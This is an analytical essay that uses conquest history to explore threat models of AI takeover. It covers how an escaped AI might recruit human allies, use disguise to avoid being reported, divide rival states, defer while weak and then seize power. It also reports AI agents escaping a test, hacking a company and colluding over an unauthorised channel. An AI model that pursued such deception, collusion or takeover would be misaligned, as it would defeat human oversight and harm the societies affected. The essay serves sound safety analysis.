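Some people might side with an AI system out of sympathy. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and said he had introduced it to a lawyer at its request. In 2025 many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. These cases show that some people will act on a chatbot's behalf, at some personal sacrifice, without any promise of a reward. However, neither Lemoine nor the protesters were trying to give an AI system power over anyone.

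### Why a helper would believe the promise

The history of the conquests gives people a reason not to ally with an AI system. The Spaniards later imposed their rule on the peoples who had fought beside them, and Kokotajlo notes that this violated treaties the Spaniards had signed. Shulman made the same point to Patel. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, anyone thinking of helping an AI system can read about this history beforehand.

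A simple calculation shows how much trust a helper would need. Let B be what the helper gains if the AI keeps its promise, L what the helper loses if it does not, and p the chance that it does. Gains and losses are both measured against what would happen if the helper refused. Helping is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (B + L)

If a helper would lose nine times as much from betrayal as it would gain from an honest deal, it must be more than 90 percent sure that the AI will keep its word. Few governments could be that sure of any foreign power, let alone of an AI system that had escaped from its makers.

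But L depends on what the helper expects to happen if it refuses. A government that thinks the AI will win anyway, with some other country's help, has less to lose by joining it. If that belief lowers L to equal B, the helper needs to be only a little over 50 percent sure that it can trust the AI. Shulman's argument that somebody else will accept matters because it weakens the case for refusing without making the AI any more trustworthy.

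The AI could also give something first. Shulman accepted that there would be "trust issues" and suggested handing over things whose benefits the other side could verify at once. A country does not need to trust the designer of a new radar if its own engineers can build and test it. Trading in small steps would also help, since a helper who was cheated could stop after losing only one instalment.

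Paying in instalments works only while both sides expect more exchanges. If both know which exchange will be the last, the AI has no reason to pay for that help, so the helper has no reason to provide it. The same reasoning then applies to the exchange before it, and so on back to the first. Real partners usually avoid this problem because neither knows when the relationship will end. An AI system might have a much better idea of this than its helpers, because it would know how soon its robots could do the helpers' work.

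Shulman argued that an AI might keep its word because treating its helpers well would take few of its resources. This seems right for an AI system that controlled the world's resources, since keeping one country comfortable would use a tiny part of them. However, this would give the AI a reason to keep its word only if it wanted its helpers to be treated well, and they would have no good way of finding out what it wanted.

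Better tools for examining AI systems might make an AI's promises to human allies more credible. Shulman hopes that researchers will develop "neural lie detectors", which would look for dishonesty in a system's internal workings. These would mainly help people catch hostile systems. But if the detectors were reliable, an AI that intended to reward its allies could let them check that its promise was sincere, which no conquistador could do. Its allies would also learn in detail how it worked, and they could use that knowledge against it.

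An AI system that could not earn trust as an AI could pretend to be someone else. Patel suggested that it might pose as a criminal gang that could not rent computers from the usual companies. He also gave Lyndon Johnson as a human example of false loyalty. Johnson spent decades convincing conservative southern politicians that he was on their side, then as president did more for liberal causes than almost anyone. His supporters were experienced politicians who had known him for years, but he really was a southern politician with a career they could follow. An AI would have to invent such a past and keep it consistent.

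### How well AI systems persuade

All of these methods depend on persuading people, and AI systems are already very good at doing that in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

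AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though they had strong incentives. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Extra points for AI |
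|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

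Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by fitting in more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when they slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false. This explanation fits their data well, but it describes how to win arguments about policy. The same method might fail in recruitment, where a long list of reasons to commit fraud might only alarm a nervous accountant.

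In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's larger effect on actual donations makes it harder to dismiss the other results as mere survey answers.

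When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations, from either AI or canvassers, when they offered participants in the fourth experiment a new £1 bonus.

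### From a conversation to a conspiracy

Giving 20 pence to a children's charity is legal, popular and quick, whereas helping an AI system hide from its owners might involve breaking the law and lying to colleagues for months. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, so the experiments did not test whether an AI could get a stranger to listen.

Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, either, but a person considering a serious crime can sleep on it, ask a friend or consult another AI system. Since the effect of one conversation fades, the recruiter would have to keep talking to its helpers, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. Shulman thought AI systems would be better negotiators than any human, but he also warned Patel that people resist persuasion a good deal and that persuasion would be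 only one of several tools.

However, experiments that measure how much people are persuaded on average could make recruitment look harder than it is. An AI system could contact a million people and work only with the few who were lonely, greedy or angry enough to agree.

People who refuse to help can report the AI, which limits this approach. Suppose each person the AI contacts agrees with probability a, reports the contact with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. If one report exposes the plan, the chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it is a / (a + r), and the chance of finding n helpers before then is (a / (a + r))^n.

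If 2 percent of the people an AI asks agree to help and 1 percent report it (both figures are invented), the AI has a two-in-three chance of recruiting one helper before anyone reports it, but less than a 2 percent chance of recruiting ten. If it becomes persuasive enough that 4 percent agree, its chance of recruiting ten rises to about 11 percent. If it instead disguises the request so well that only one person in 10,000 reports it, that chance is about 95 percent, even with only 2 percent agreeing.

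In this model, looking harmless helps an AI system far more than being persuasive. The model is too strict in one way, because the authorities might ignore a single report or fail to connect it with others, and people report online fraud all the time without stopping it. Still, it suggests that an AI system would use unwitting helpers wherever it could and tell very few people the truth. It also suggests that a quick, well-publicised way to report suspicious requests would protect people better than training them to win arguments with a chatbot, which did little for the debaters.

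### When a person recruits the AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the reverse danger in 2025, in which a person or small group seizes power with AI systems as collaborators. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and many coups have failed because these people refused. If AI systems could do the same work, such refusals would no longer protect against a coup.

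They identify three things that would make such a coup easier. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that remains after a government or army adopts them. Or a small group inside an AI company or government could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, develop weapons or attack computer networks.

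AI systems could make a plot much easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. If a plot needs 10,000 people and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. If AI systems reduce the number to 100, the chance is about 90 percent. Real plotters tell most of their soldiers nothing until the last moment, so the first figure understates the chance that an ordinary coup stays secret. But those soldiers can still refuse the order when it comes, which an AI system built to obey would not do.

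In a coup led by a general or a company's chief executive, AI systems would provide the staff the leader lacked. The leader would already have legal authority, access to buildings and people who are used to obeying, all of which an AI system would otherwise have to get by fraud or force. That makes him a more useful collaborator than anyone an AI could hire online, and the AI would not have to approach him.

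If the AI systems stayed loyal, the result would be a human dictatorship rather than an AI takeover. If they did not, the leader would have little protection. He would have put AI systems in charge of his army and administration because he could not rely on people, and most of the people who might have helped him control those systems would oppose him.

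## Divided opponents and divided conquerors

Peoples who all want an invader to fail may still not fight it together, sometimes because each fears a neighbour more than the invader. In February 1757 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, made peace with the English East India Company, which had just retaken Calcutta from him. An Afghan army had sacked Delhi the month before, and he feared it would march on Bengal next. The Company overthrew him less than five months after the peace.

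Others stay out because they hope to gain from a war between their enemies. In 1803 the Company went to war with the Marathas, a confederacy of ruling families in western and central India. Yashwant Rao Holkar, the head of one family, held back while the Company defeated two of the others, and the next year he had to fight it alone. Holkar had reason to hold back, since he had fought one of those families in 1802 and would have been safer if that family and the Company had worn each other out.

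A ruler may also refuse to fight because he expects everyone else to give in. Suppose ten rulers can keep an invader out only if all ten fight. Each loses 100 if the invader wins, and going to war costs 10 whatever happens. A ruler's decision to fight changes the outcome only if the other nine fight too, so if each of them does so with probability p, fighting is worthwhile when

100 × p⁹ > 10

This requires p to be above about 0.77. If every ruler thinks each of the others is 80 percent likely to fight, the chance that all nine do is about 13 percent, which is just enough to make fighting worthwhile. At 75 percent, the chance falls below 8 percent, and each ruler does better by staying at home. A rumour that makes the rulers slightly less sure of one another could therefore end their resistance, even though none of them has become weaker or more sympathetic to the invader.

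### How many have to resist

Ten fairly reliable rulers will rarely all resist. If each resists with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all ten resist with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Now suppose there are three rulers, each just as likely to resist, and any two can stop the invader, so the defence can survive one of them giving in. The defence then succeeds with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent.

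Real rulers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If they always copied each other, the ten and the three would both resist 80 percent of the time. Copying would help the ten a great deal and slightly hurt the three.

### Plassey and Buxar

The Company gained control of Bengal, one of the richest provinces of India, after a battle in which most of the opposing army did not fight. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,100 Company troops, about 2,100 of them Indian infantry. The usual estimate for Siraj's army is about 50,000 men, with 53 guns. But three of his commanders, including Mir Jafar, had conspired with the Company and kept their divisions out of the fighting, which left about 12,000 men under two loyal officers.

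Mir Jafar had promised to help Clive in return for the throne, but he did not commit himself until he could see who was winning. During the battle Clive could not tell whose side Mir Jafar was on. When a cannon shot killed Mir Madan, one of the two loyal officers, Siraj consulted Mir Jafar, who advised him to withdraw. The withdrawal became a rout. The Company had 27 dead and 50 wounded, about 2.5 percent of its force.

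Besides the commanders, the conspirators included the Jagat Seths, the most powerful bankers in Bengal. They had helped an earlier nawab seize the throne in 1740, so they had good reason to expect the Company to help them replace an unpopular ruler and then go back to trading. Like the Tlaxcalans, they judged the newcomers by the politics they already knew. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid Clive alone £234,000. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, but Mir Qasim was less obedient than it had hoped, and in 1763 it put Mir Jafar back.

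Mir Qasim then formed a coalition, which Siraj had not managed to do. His allies were Shuja-ud-Daula, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. The Company defeated their armies at Buxar in October 1764. The table uses Lanchester's laws to estimate the advantage each Company soldier needed in the two battles.

| Battle | Company troops | Opposing troops | Advantage needed, linear law | Advantage needed, square law |
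|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, if all of Siraj's army had fought | 3,100 | 50,000 | 16 | 260 |
| Plassey, counting only the loyal divisions | 3,100 | 12,000 | 4 | 15 |
| Buxar | 7,072 | 40,112 | 6 | 32 |

The conspiracy reduced the advantage the Company needed at Plassey to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been under the linear law, and about a seventeenth under the square law. Buxar is better evidence for military superiority, because the Company won while outnumbered nearly six to one, without an enemy commander conspiring with it as Mir Jafar had. It was also a much harder fight, in which about 12 percent of the Company's men were killed, wounded or missing. So disunity does not fully explain the Company's victories in Bengal. By 1764 its infantry could beat a much larger army, although most of the Company's infantrymen were Indian.

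The coalition at Buxar was divided, however. Shuja had taken Mir Qasim's treasure and turned him out of the camp shortly before the battle, and the emperor made terms with the Company soon after. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. We can't tell from Buxar how the Company would have done against three rulers who trusted one another.

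### The Company among rival states

Bengal's taxes paid for more Indian soldiers, whom the Company then used against other states. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the Company's army at nearly 200,000 men by 1803. Before it reached that size, the Company still had to worry about its enemies uniting against it.

In 1780 Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore in southern India, joined the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad against the East India Company. At Pollilur that September, his army destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men, the worst defeat the Company had yet suffered in India. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, responded by dealing with the coalition one member at a time. He returned a disputed district to the Nizam, paid off one of the Maratha families and made a separate peace with the rest in 1782. Mysore fought on alone and made peace in 1784.

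Ten years after Pollilur, the Marathas and the Nizam joined the Company in a war against Haidar's son, Tipu Sultan, who lost about half his territory. In 1799 the Company killed Tipu with the Nizam's help, while the Marathas stayed neutral. The Marathas then fought the Company in 1803 without Mysore to help them.

Each of these choices made some sense at the time. Mysore had been a dangerous neighbour to both the Nizam and the Marathas, and Tipu's defeat brought them land. But every war also removed a possible member of the next coalition against the Company. The rivalries between these states already existed, and the Company did not need all of them on its side at once, as long as it could keep the next one it fought more or less isolated.

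The sequence also partly fits the military-superiority explanation, because Indian states would have had less reason to buy the Company's help if its troops had been no better than theirs. They knew the Company's troops were better, and several hired European officers to train their own armies. By 1803 some of the Maratha infantry and artillery were very good, and their battles with the Company were close and bloody. As the gap in quality shrank, the Company depended more on its enemies' divisions and on money from Bengal.

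### One centre or many

Unity under a single ruler also has a weakness, as the capture of Atahualpa showed. An invader who seizes the one person or city that everyone obeys may gain the rest without fighting for it.

The Maya had no such centre. The Spanish began their campaigns in Yucatán in 1527 but did not found Mérida, their capital there, until 1542. The Itza, a Maya people living around a lake in what is now northern Guatemala, kept their independence until 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell. The Itza held out partly because the Maya were fragmented, but also because they lived deep in the forest and had no gold or silver to attract an expedition. Spain might therefore have taken nearly as long to subdue a united Maya kingdom in the same place.

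Having several centres makes complete conquest less likely. If an invader has a 30 percent chance of bringing down any one centre, a state with a single centre has a 30 percent chance of falling. If there are five centres and each stands or falls independently, the chance that all five fall is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

This result may not hold if the centres share a weakness. If there is a 10 percent chance that all five have the same flaw and that an invader can use it to bring them all down, the chance of losing everything is at least 10 percent, more than 40 times higher than if the centres fell independently. Five centres are also worse than one if the invader only wants a foothold, because the chance that at least one of the five falls is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

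Having many independent centres is different from being disunited, although the two often go together. With many centres, the survivors can carry on after one is lost, but if they are disunited they may not help one another. The Maya in Guatemala had many centres and were also disunited. In 1524 the Kaqchikel kingdom helped the Spanish defeat the K'iche' kingdom, then rebelled within months over Spanish demands for tribute.

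The Aztec Empire had the disadvantages of both arrangements, because it had only one centre that mattered and few of its subjects were willing to defend it. In *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate study based on Nahuatl accounts, Gardiner argues that the Aztecs left their subjects' governments in place and relied on a reputation for overwhelming force. This took fewer resources than occupying the provinces, and it worked as long as there was no serious rival. But it gave the subject cities no attachment to the empire, and they began to defect once Spanish weapons and disease had made the Aztecs look beatable. The capital depended on these cities for food, and the lake around it was too salty to drink.

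Gardiner also thinks that Tlaxcala had too few warriors to threaten a united empire. This suggests that the Aztecs' loose system was safe against every enemy they knew, and that it looked like a mistake only once they faced an unfamiliar one.

### Competing states and laboratories

States and AI laboratories have the same reasons not to unite. A government might know that an AI system was dangerous and still use it because it feared a rival state more. A laboratory that stopped work on such a system would bear all the losses from stopping, while its competitors shared the benefit. If each laboratory expects the others to continue, stopping alone looks pointless, even to people who would gladly stop if the others did too.

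Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, once hoped that a responsible company would reach advanced AI a few months ahead of the rest and use its lead to make the system safe. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel's 2025 interview with him and the blogger Scott Alexander, he said he had lost most of that hope. He now expects the leader to carry on without seriously changing its plans. He said many people in these companies either think their systems are already well-behaved or expect to solve the problems as they go.

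As with the ten rulers, the number of parties that have to hold firm matters. If one reckless laboratory is enough to cause a disaster, then ten laboratories that are each careful with probability 0.8 will all be careful only 11 percent of the time. An agreement between them might raise that 0.8. But some forms of resistance need far fewer parties to hold firm. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, points out that even the United States relies for its chips on Dutch machines and on factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. If three countries each supply something essential and each would cut off a dangerous project with probability 0.8, at least one would do so more than 99 percent of the time. The project could then get no new chips, but the chips it already had would keep working.

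Depending on a few suppliers helps much less when the danger comes from what they supply. If a country's banks, ministries, hospitals and army all run on the same AI model, they amount to a single centre, even if they are formally separate, because a flaw or hidden goal in the model would be present in all of them. Buying from five companies would help only if their systems did not share the flaw, and companies that train on similar data with similar methods may well make similar mistakes.

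An organisation under attack from one company's AI has an obvious reason to want another company's AI for its defence, and a recent incident gives a small example. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. That does not prove that an American model would have failed.

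Uniting divided groups can also create a single centre of power. If a government merged its country's AI laboratories into one national project, they would stop racing each other, but an AI that gained control of that project would have no domestic rival of similar strength. Kokotajlo leaned towards nationalisation when he spoke to Patel, mainly because he trusted the companies less than he used to, though he worried about the secrecy it would bring. Patel thought nationalisation would make an arms race with China more likely. If he is right, the merger would replace a contest between companies with a more dangerous one between states. Patel also raised the opposite idea of slowing the leading company so that several stayed level, but Kokotajlo seemed to doubt that the companies could be persuaded.

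### Patel's comparison with the East India Company

Patel compared what he fears from AI to the Company's conquests in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025), an interview posted in August 2025 about how advanced AI might change the economy and world politics. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment* quotes him on his main worry, which was "the AI playing us off each other", rather than people playing AI systems off against one another. He said the Company had done this to India's provinces until, at some point, people realised that it controlled the country. He added that a few hundred conquistadors had taken an empire of 10 million people, and that this had happened two or three times.

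The Indian half of this comparison holds up well. Hastings broke up a coalition by making separate offers to its members, and an AI that could talk to every government at once would be well placed to do the same. But Patel doesn't mention that the offers were attractive because the Company had a trained army and, after 1765, a large and regular income. An AI would need something of comparable value to give or withhold, and even clever diplomacy might achieve very little without it.

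It is also hard to say when Indians could have realised that the Company controlled India. It could choose Bengal's ruler after 1757 and collected Bengal's taxes from 1765, but it could still have lost the south in 1780, and it did not finally defeat the Marathas until 1818. At each stage a ruler could reasonably think that the Company was one power among several. People who expect an AI takeover to happen at a single moment might miss it in the same way.

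### Would the AI systems be united?

Patel's worry rests on the assumption that people are divided and the AI is not, but he questioned this himself in his interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. He pointed out that many theories of history have predicted that a class, such as industrial workers, would unite against another because its members shared an interest. Mostly these classes did not unite, and Patel saw no reason to expect a million copies of an AI to do so.

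Alexander replied that human groups have often destroyed other groups. He thinks this happens most when one side has an overwhelming advantage and everyone can tell who belongs to which side, and he expects both to be true of AI. It seems likely enough that the sides would be easy to tell apart. The overwhelming advantage is less convincing as an answer to Patel, because AI systems might have to unite before they had one.

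Kokotajlo added that most of the AIs in a data centre would be copies of each other, and so far more alike than any group of people. But copies might not cooperate if each wants power for itself, just as two identical captains who each want to be governor of Mexico are enemies. They would have more reason to cooperate if they all wanted the same state of the world, which they could bring about together.

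There is now some evidence about how copies behave. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together, and some put the group ahead of their own tasks. This makes it hard to argue that AI agents will not cooperate against their developers' wishes. But these agents all came from one company and had similar tests to pass, so the incident is little evidence of whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate, or whether copies would stay united if they had real power to divide.

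### Conquerors who fought each other

Kokotajlo's other reply to Patel was that conquerors do not have to be united. Cortés had sailed to Mexico in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who in 1520 sent Pánfilo de Narváez with at least 800 men to arrest him. Cortés left part of his force in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast with about 300 men, and sent gold to some of Narváez's soldiers to win them over. Then he attacked at night and captured Narváez. Most of the defeated men joined him.

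A quarrel among the Spaniards thus gave Cortés a larger army, but it also nearly ruined him. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. According to Spanish chroniclers, smallpox arrived with Narváez's expedition, so the attempt to stop Cortés may have helped to destroy his enemies.

The Aztecs had little time to exploit the split between the two Spanish armies. Spanish accounts say that the captive emperor, Moctezuma, exchanged messages with Narváez, but the fighting between the armies was over in one night. If it had lasted a year, the Aztecs might have been able to bargain with both sides or wait for them to weaken each other.

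In Peru the conquerors did stay divided for years. Pizarro's party defeated that of his former partner, Diego de Almagro, outside Cuzco in 1538. Manco Inca, still holding out in the mountains, later sheltered several of Almagro's followers who were fleeing the Spanish authorities. They murdered him in the mid-1540s, apparently hoping for a pardon. The fugitives had quarrelled with Manco's enemies, but they would gain more by returning to the Spanish side than by staying loyal to him. People who took in the losing side of a conflict between AI systems would have to ask what it could still gain by betraying them.

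### Why a divided side might attack early

The economist James Miller has argued that rivalry between AI systems could make them attack humanity too soon. In his view, Cortés would not wait until Spain was strong enough to be sure of winning, because another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. Several groups of AI systems, all gaining power, could face the same choice. Whichever moved first could seize data centres and other valuable but poorly defended resources, but it would also start a war with humans that it might lose.

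A formula makes the choice clearer. Suppose a group that attacks now wins with probability s, and that if it waits a year it would win with probability t. While it waits, there is a probability r that a rival attacks first and takes everything. Attacking now is better if

s > (1 − r)t

Suppose a group has a 30 percent chance of winning if it attacks now and an 80 percent chance if it attacks next year, but can't win if a rival moves first. If the rival is 70 percent likely to move before next year, waiting gives the group only a 24 percent chance, so it should attack now even though it will probably lose. If the rival is only 50 percent likely to move, waiting gives the group a 40 percent chance, so it should wait.

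If human allies raised the second group's present chance of winning from 30 to 45 percent, it would do better to attack now. Miller concludes that an AI might want human help because it needs to win before another AI does, even though AI systems as a whole would soon be able to do without that help. Its allies might believe they were defending humanity against the worse of two AIs. He also warns that an AI unsure of victory has more reason than one that could win easily to terrorize people into submission, as Cortés did.

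The formula assumes that losing to another AI is as bad for the group as losing to humans. If the rivals wanted similar things, or could make a deal they trusted each other to keep, neither would need to hurry. Miller lists further assumptions, including that no AI improves so fast that it far surpasses all the others. His argument is most plausible when several AI systems have different goals and roughly equal strength.

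An early attack that failed would be much better for humanity than a later one that succeeded. But defeating the first attacker would not remove the rivals it had been racing against. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, they could not stop more Spaniards from coming with the same aims.

Rivalry between conquerors has sometimes protected the people they might have conquered. In the 1890s Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of the country alone, because each preferred an independent state there to a border with the other. Siam kept its independence, but by 1909 it had ceded large territories to both. Two AI systems strong enough to deter each other might leave humans in a similar position, until one pulled ahead or the two found it easier to divide what humans controlled.

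## Deference to stronger powers before expansion

Siam kept its independence because two stronger powers blocked each other. Before about 1750, Europeans trading in Asia were usually the weaker party themselves, and most survived by accepting subordination to the states whose coasts they used. Sharman thinks this deference explains even more of Europe's early expansion than local allies do.

Europeans had little choice but to defer to stronger powers on land. According to Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy*, the Ottoman, Mughal, Ming and Qing empires had far more people, territory and soldiers than any European state, and some were larger than all the European great powers combined. Japan sent well over 100,000 troops to Korea in the 1590s, more than any European power could send overseas before the nineteenth century.

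### What Europeans gave and what they got

Europeans usually offered money, ceremonies of submission and help at sea. In return they got permission to trade and a safe place to do it.

| Host | What the Europeans gave | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Mughal India | Petitions, gifts, customs duties and occasional help against raiders | Trading rights, warehouses and official protection |
| Persia | English ships to help take Hormuz from the Portuguese in 1622 | Trading privileges and a share of customs revenue |
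| Japan | Regular visits of homage by the Dutch, and a ship's guns against Japanese rebels in 1638 | The only European trading post in the country after 1641 |
| China | Ground rent and duties from the Portuguese at Macau | A permanent port |
| West African coast | Rent and gifts to local rulers | Land for forts, and access to the trade in gold and enslaved people |

In India, the English and Dutch companies petitioned the Mughal emperors much as Indian subjects did, and relied on Mughal patrons to support their requests. *The Diplomatic Repertoires of the East India Companies in Mughal South Asia* (Van Meersbergen, 2019) bases this on about fifty diplomatic episodes between 1608 and 1717. The emperors made trading privileges conditional on submission and service, which gave the foreigners a place in the empire's political system.

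Some of the service was military. When the Marathas raided Surat, the Company's main Indian port, in 1664, the head of its council there used a handful of Europeans and a few mercenaries to help the Mughal governor drive them off. The emperor Aurangzeb honoured the council head for it, according to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*.

The same Europeans behaved very differently at sea. The Portuguese claimed authority over the whole Indian Ocean. They made merchants buy passes to sail on it and plundered or sank ships without them. Sharman calls this a protection racket, and the Dutch later ran one of their own. European ships could stay at a distance and shoot holes in enemy ships at the waterline, and their sturdy hulls withstood the smaller guns on Asian ships. European ships lost much of this advantage near the shore and in rivers.

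Asian empires mostly chose not to fight Europeans for control of the sea. China could have built a large navy, since it had sent expeditions of up to 26,000 people as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433. The Mughals found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a fleet, and one ruler of Gujarat dismissed wars at sea as "merchants' affairs".

Europeans therefore deferred to states that could destroy them and bullied weaker ones. They submitted at the Mughal court because the Mughals were powerful, and their sale of passes off the Indian coast was a better guide to how they would behave without that constraint.

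### Albuquerque's ports

The Portuguese used force from the start because merchants in Asia already had well-established routes to Europe. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus argue in *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* that war was the only way the Portuguese crown could break into these markets. By 1518 the king was earning more from spices than from the whole of Portugal.

Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's example of a conqueror with a modest lead, took places that his ships could reach and supply. Goa and Hormuz were on islands, and Malacca was on a strait. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, although Kokotajlo credits him with carrying out his plan by 1513.

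The Portuguese did worse when they left the shore. In January 1510 they fought their way into Calicut, on India's west coast, and burned its palace, but the defenders drove them back to their ships with heavy losses. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa that March, lost it to the sultan of Bijapur's army in May, and recaptured it in November, after the sultan had died. In 1632 a Mughal army destroyed the Portuguese settlement at Hugli in Bengal.

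Even in the places they held, the Portuguese often borrowed from local elites to pay for trade and war. Their lead at sea made them rich but never gave them a comparable lead on land. When India annexed Goa in 1961, after 451 years of Portuguese rule, Portugal still held almost nothing else in India.

### The English Company's failed war

The English East India Company tried much too early to stop deferring to the Mughals. In 1681 its directors still thought all war was against its interests. But under Sir Josiah Child, who became governor in 1686, the Company decided to trade from fortified ports that it would rule itself. This plan threatened the Mughals' authority and customs revenue.

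In 1686 the Company sent ten ships and six companies of infantry to Bengal, though three of the ships never arrived. Job Charnock, its chief there, demanded a fortified port free of duties. In October his men took Hugli by surprise, but they could not hold it against the Mughal viceroy's cavalry. The Company's soldiers had matchlock muskets that were slow to reload, too few pikemen to protect them while they reloaded, and no light field guns. Charnock ended up on an unhealthy island in the Ganges delta, where most of his remaining men died of fever. On the other side of India, a Mughal admiral landed 20,000 men at Bombay and besieged the Company's garrison in its castle.

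The Company sent envoys to ask for pardon. In February 1690 Aurangzeb granted it in return for an admission of guilt and a fine of 150,000 rupees, then about £15,000. He also demanded the return of seized goods and the expulsion of Sir John Child, the Company's commander in India, who had already died. The directors had hoped to become independent of the Mughals. Instead, they became more obviously dependent than before (Temple, Oldham and colleagues, 1929, *Indian Antiquary Vol 58*).

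Aurangzeb could have thrown the English out, but he restored their trade, released their people from prison and ordered his officials to protect them. He had reasons to be lenient. The Company's blockade had cut Bengal's customs revenue, its ships had interfered with pilgrims sailing to Mecca, and he was busy with a war in the Deccan. His armies could beat the Company wherever it landed, but they could not follow it out to sea. Later in 1690 Charnock returned to Bengal and settled at Sutanati, a village that grew into Calcutta.

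### From pardon to tax collector

In 1765, 75 years after the pardon, the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes and promised the Mughal emperor 2.6 million rupees a year in return. It had just defeated him at Buxar, but as his *diwan*, or revenue minister, it was still formally his servant. It stopped the payments within a few years, though its coins carried a Mughal emperor's name until 1835.

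History Today attributes the reversal to both English military strength and the empire's loss of cohesion. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his heirs fought over the throne and the governors of rich provinces became nearly independent. A Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739. By the time Clive fought Bengal at Plassey, the province no longer had the imperial support it had when Charnock fought it.

The Company's army had also improved. Bayonets let musketeers defend themselves against cavalry without pikemen, and Clive had quick-firing field guns, which Charnock had lacked. Wars against the French in southern India had pushed the Company to build a real army.

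The Company most likely needed both Mughal decline and greater strength of its own to take a province. The timing suggests that decline alone was not enough, since the empire was already in serious trouble by the 1720s but the Company took no province for another thirty years. It may not have wanted one, but Charnock's soldiers would have struggled against Siraj's cavalry even in 1757. A stronger Company was probably not enough either, since Clive needed conspirators to win at Plassey and would have had a much harder war against the whole empire under a ruler like Aurangzeb.

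The East India Company's expansion also depended on what it had gained by deferring to the Mughals. After the pardon it had time to fortify Calcutta, build up credit with Indian bankers and learn how Bengal's court worked. In 1717 the Mughal emperor let it trade duty-free in Bengal for 3,000 rupees a year, and quarrels over its abuse of that privilege helped lead to the war with Siraj.

### Two readings for AI

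One reading of this history is that a weaker party cooperates as long as the other side remains stronger. The East India Company's first ship reached India in 1608. In the 149 years before Plassey, the Company fought the Mughal Empire in only about four, and the rest of the time both sides profited from trade. If AI systems are like the Company in this respect, then as long as people stayed strong enough to win a conflict, they could benefit from the systems' work for generations without knowing what the systems would do with more power.

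This may be much harder with AI. The balance of power turned against the Mughals over decades, and partly because their empire fell apart. AI systems could overtake people even if human institutions were working as well as ever.

A more pessimistic reading is that deference secures the position from which the weaker party later takes control. Its good behaviour while weak is then very weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be loyal or opportunistic. A loyal AI behaves well 99 percent of the time. An opportunistic one does so 95 percent of the time while it is weak, because it occasionally misjudges its chances, as the Company did in 1686. An observer who sees a weak AI behave well should raise the probability that it is loyal only from 50 to 51 percent.

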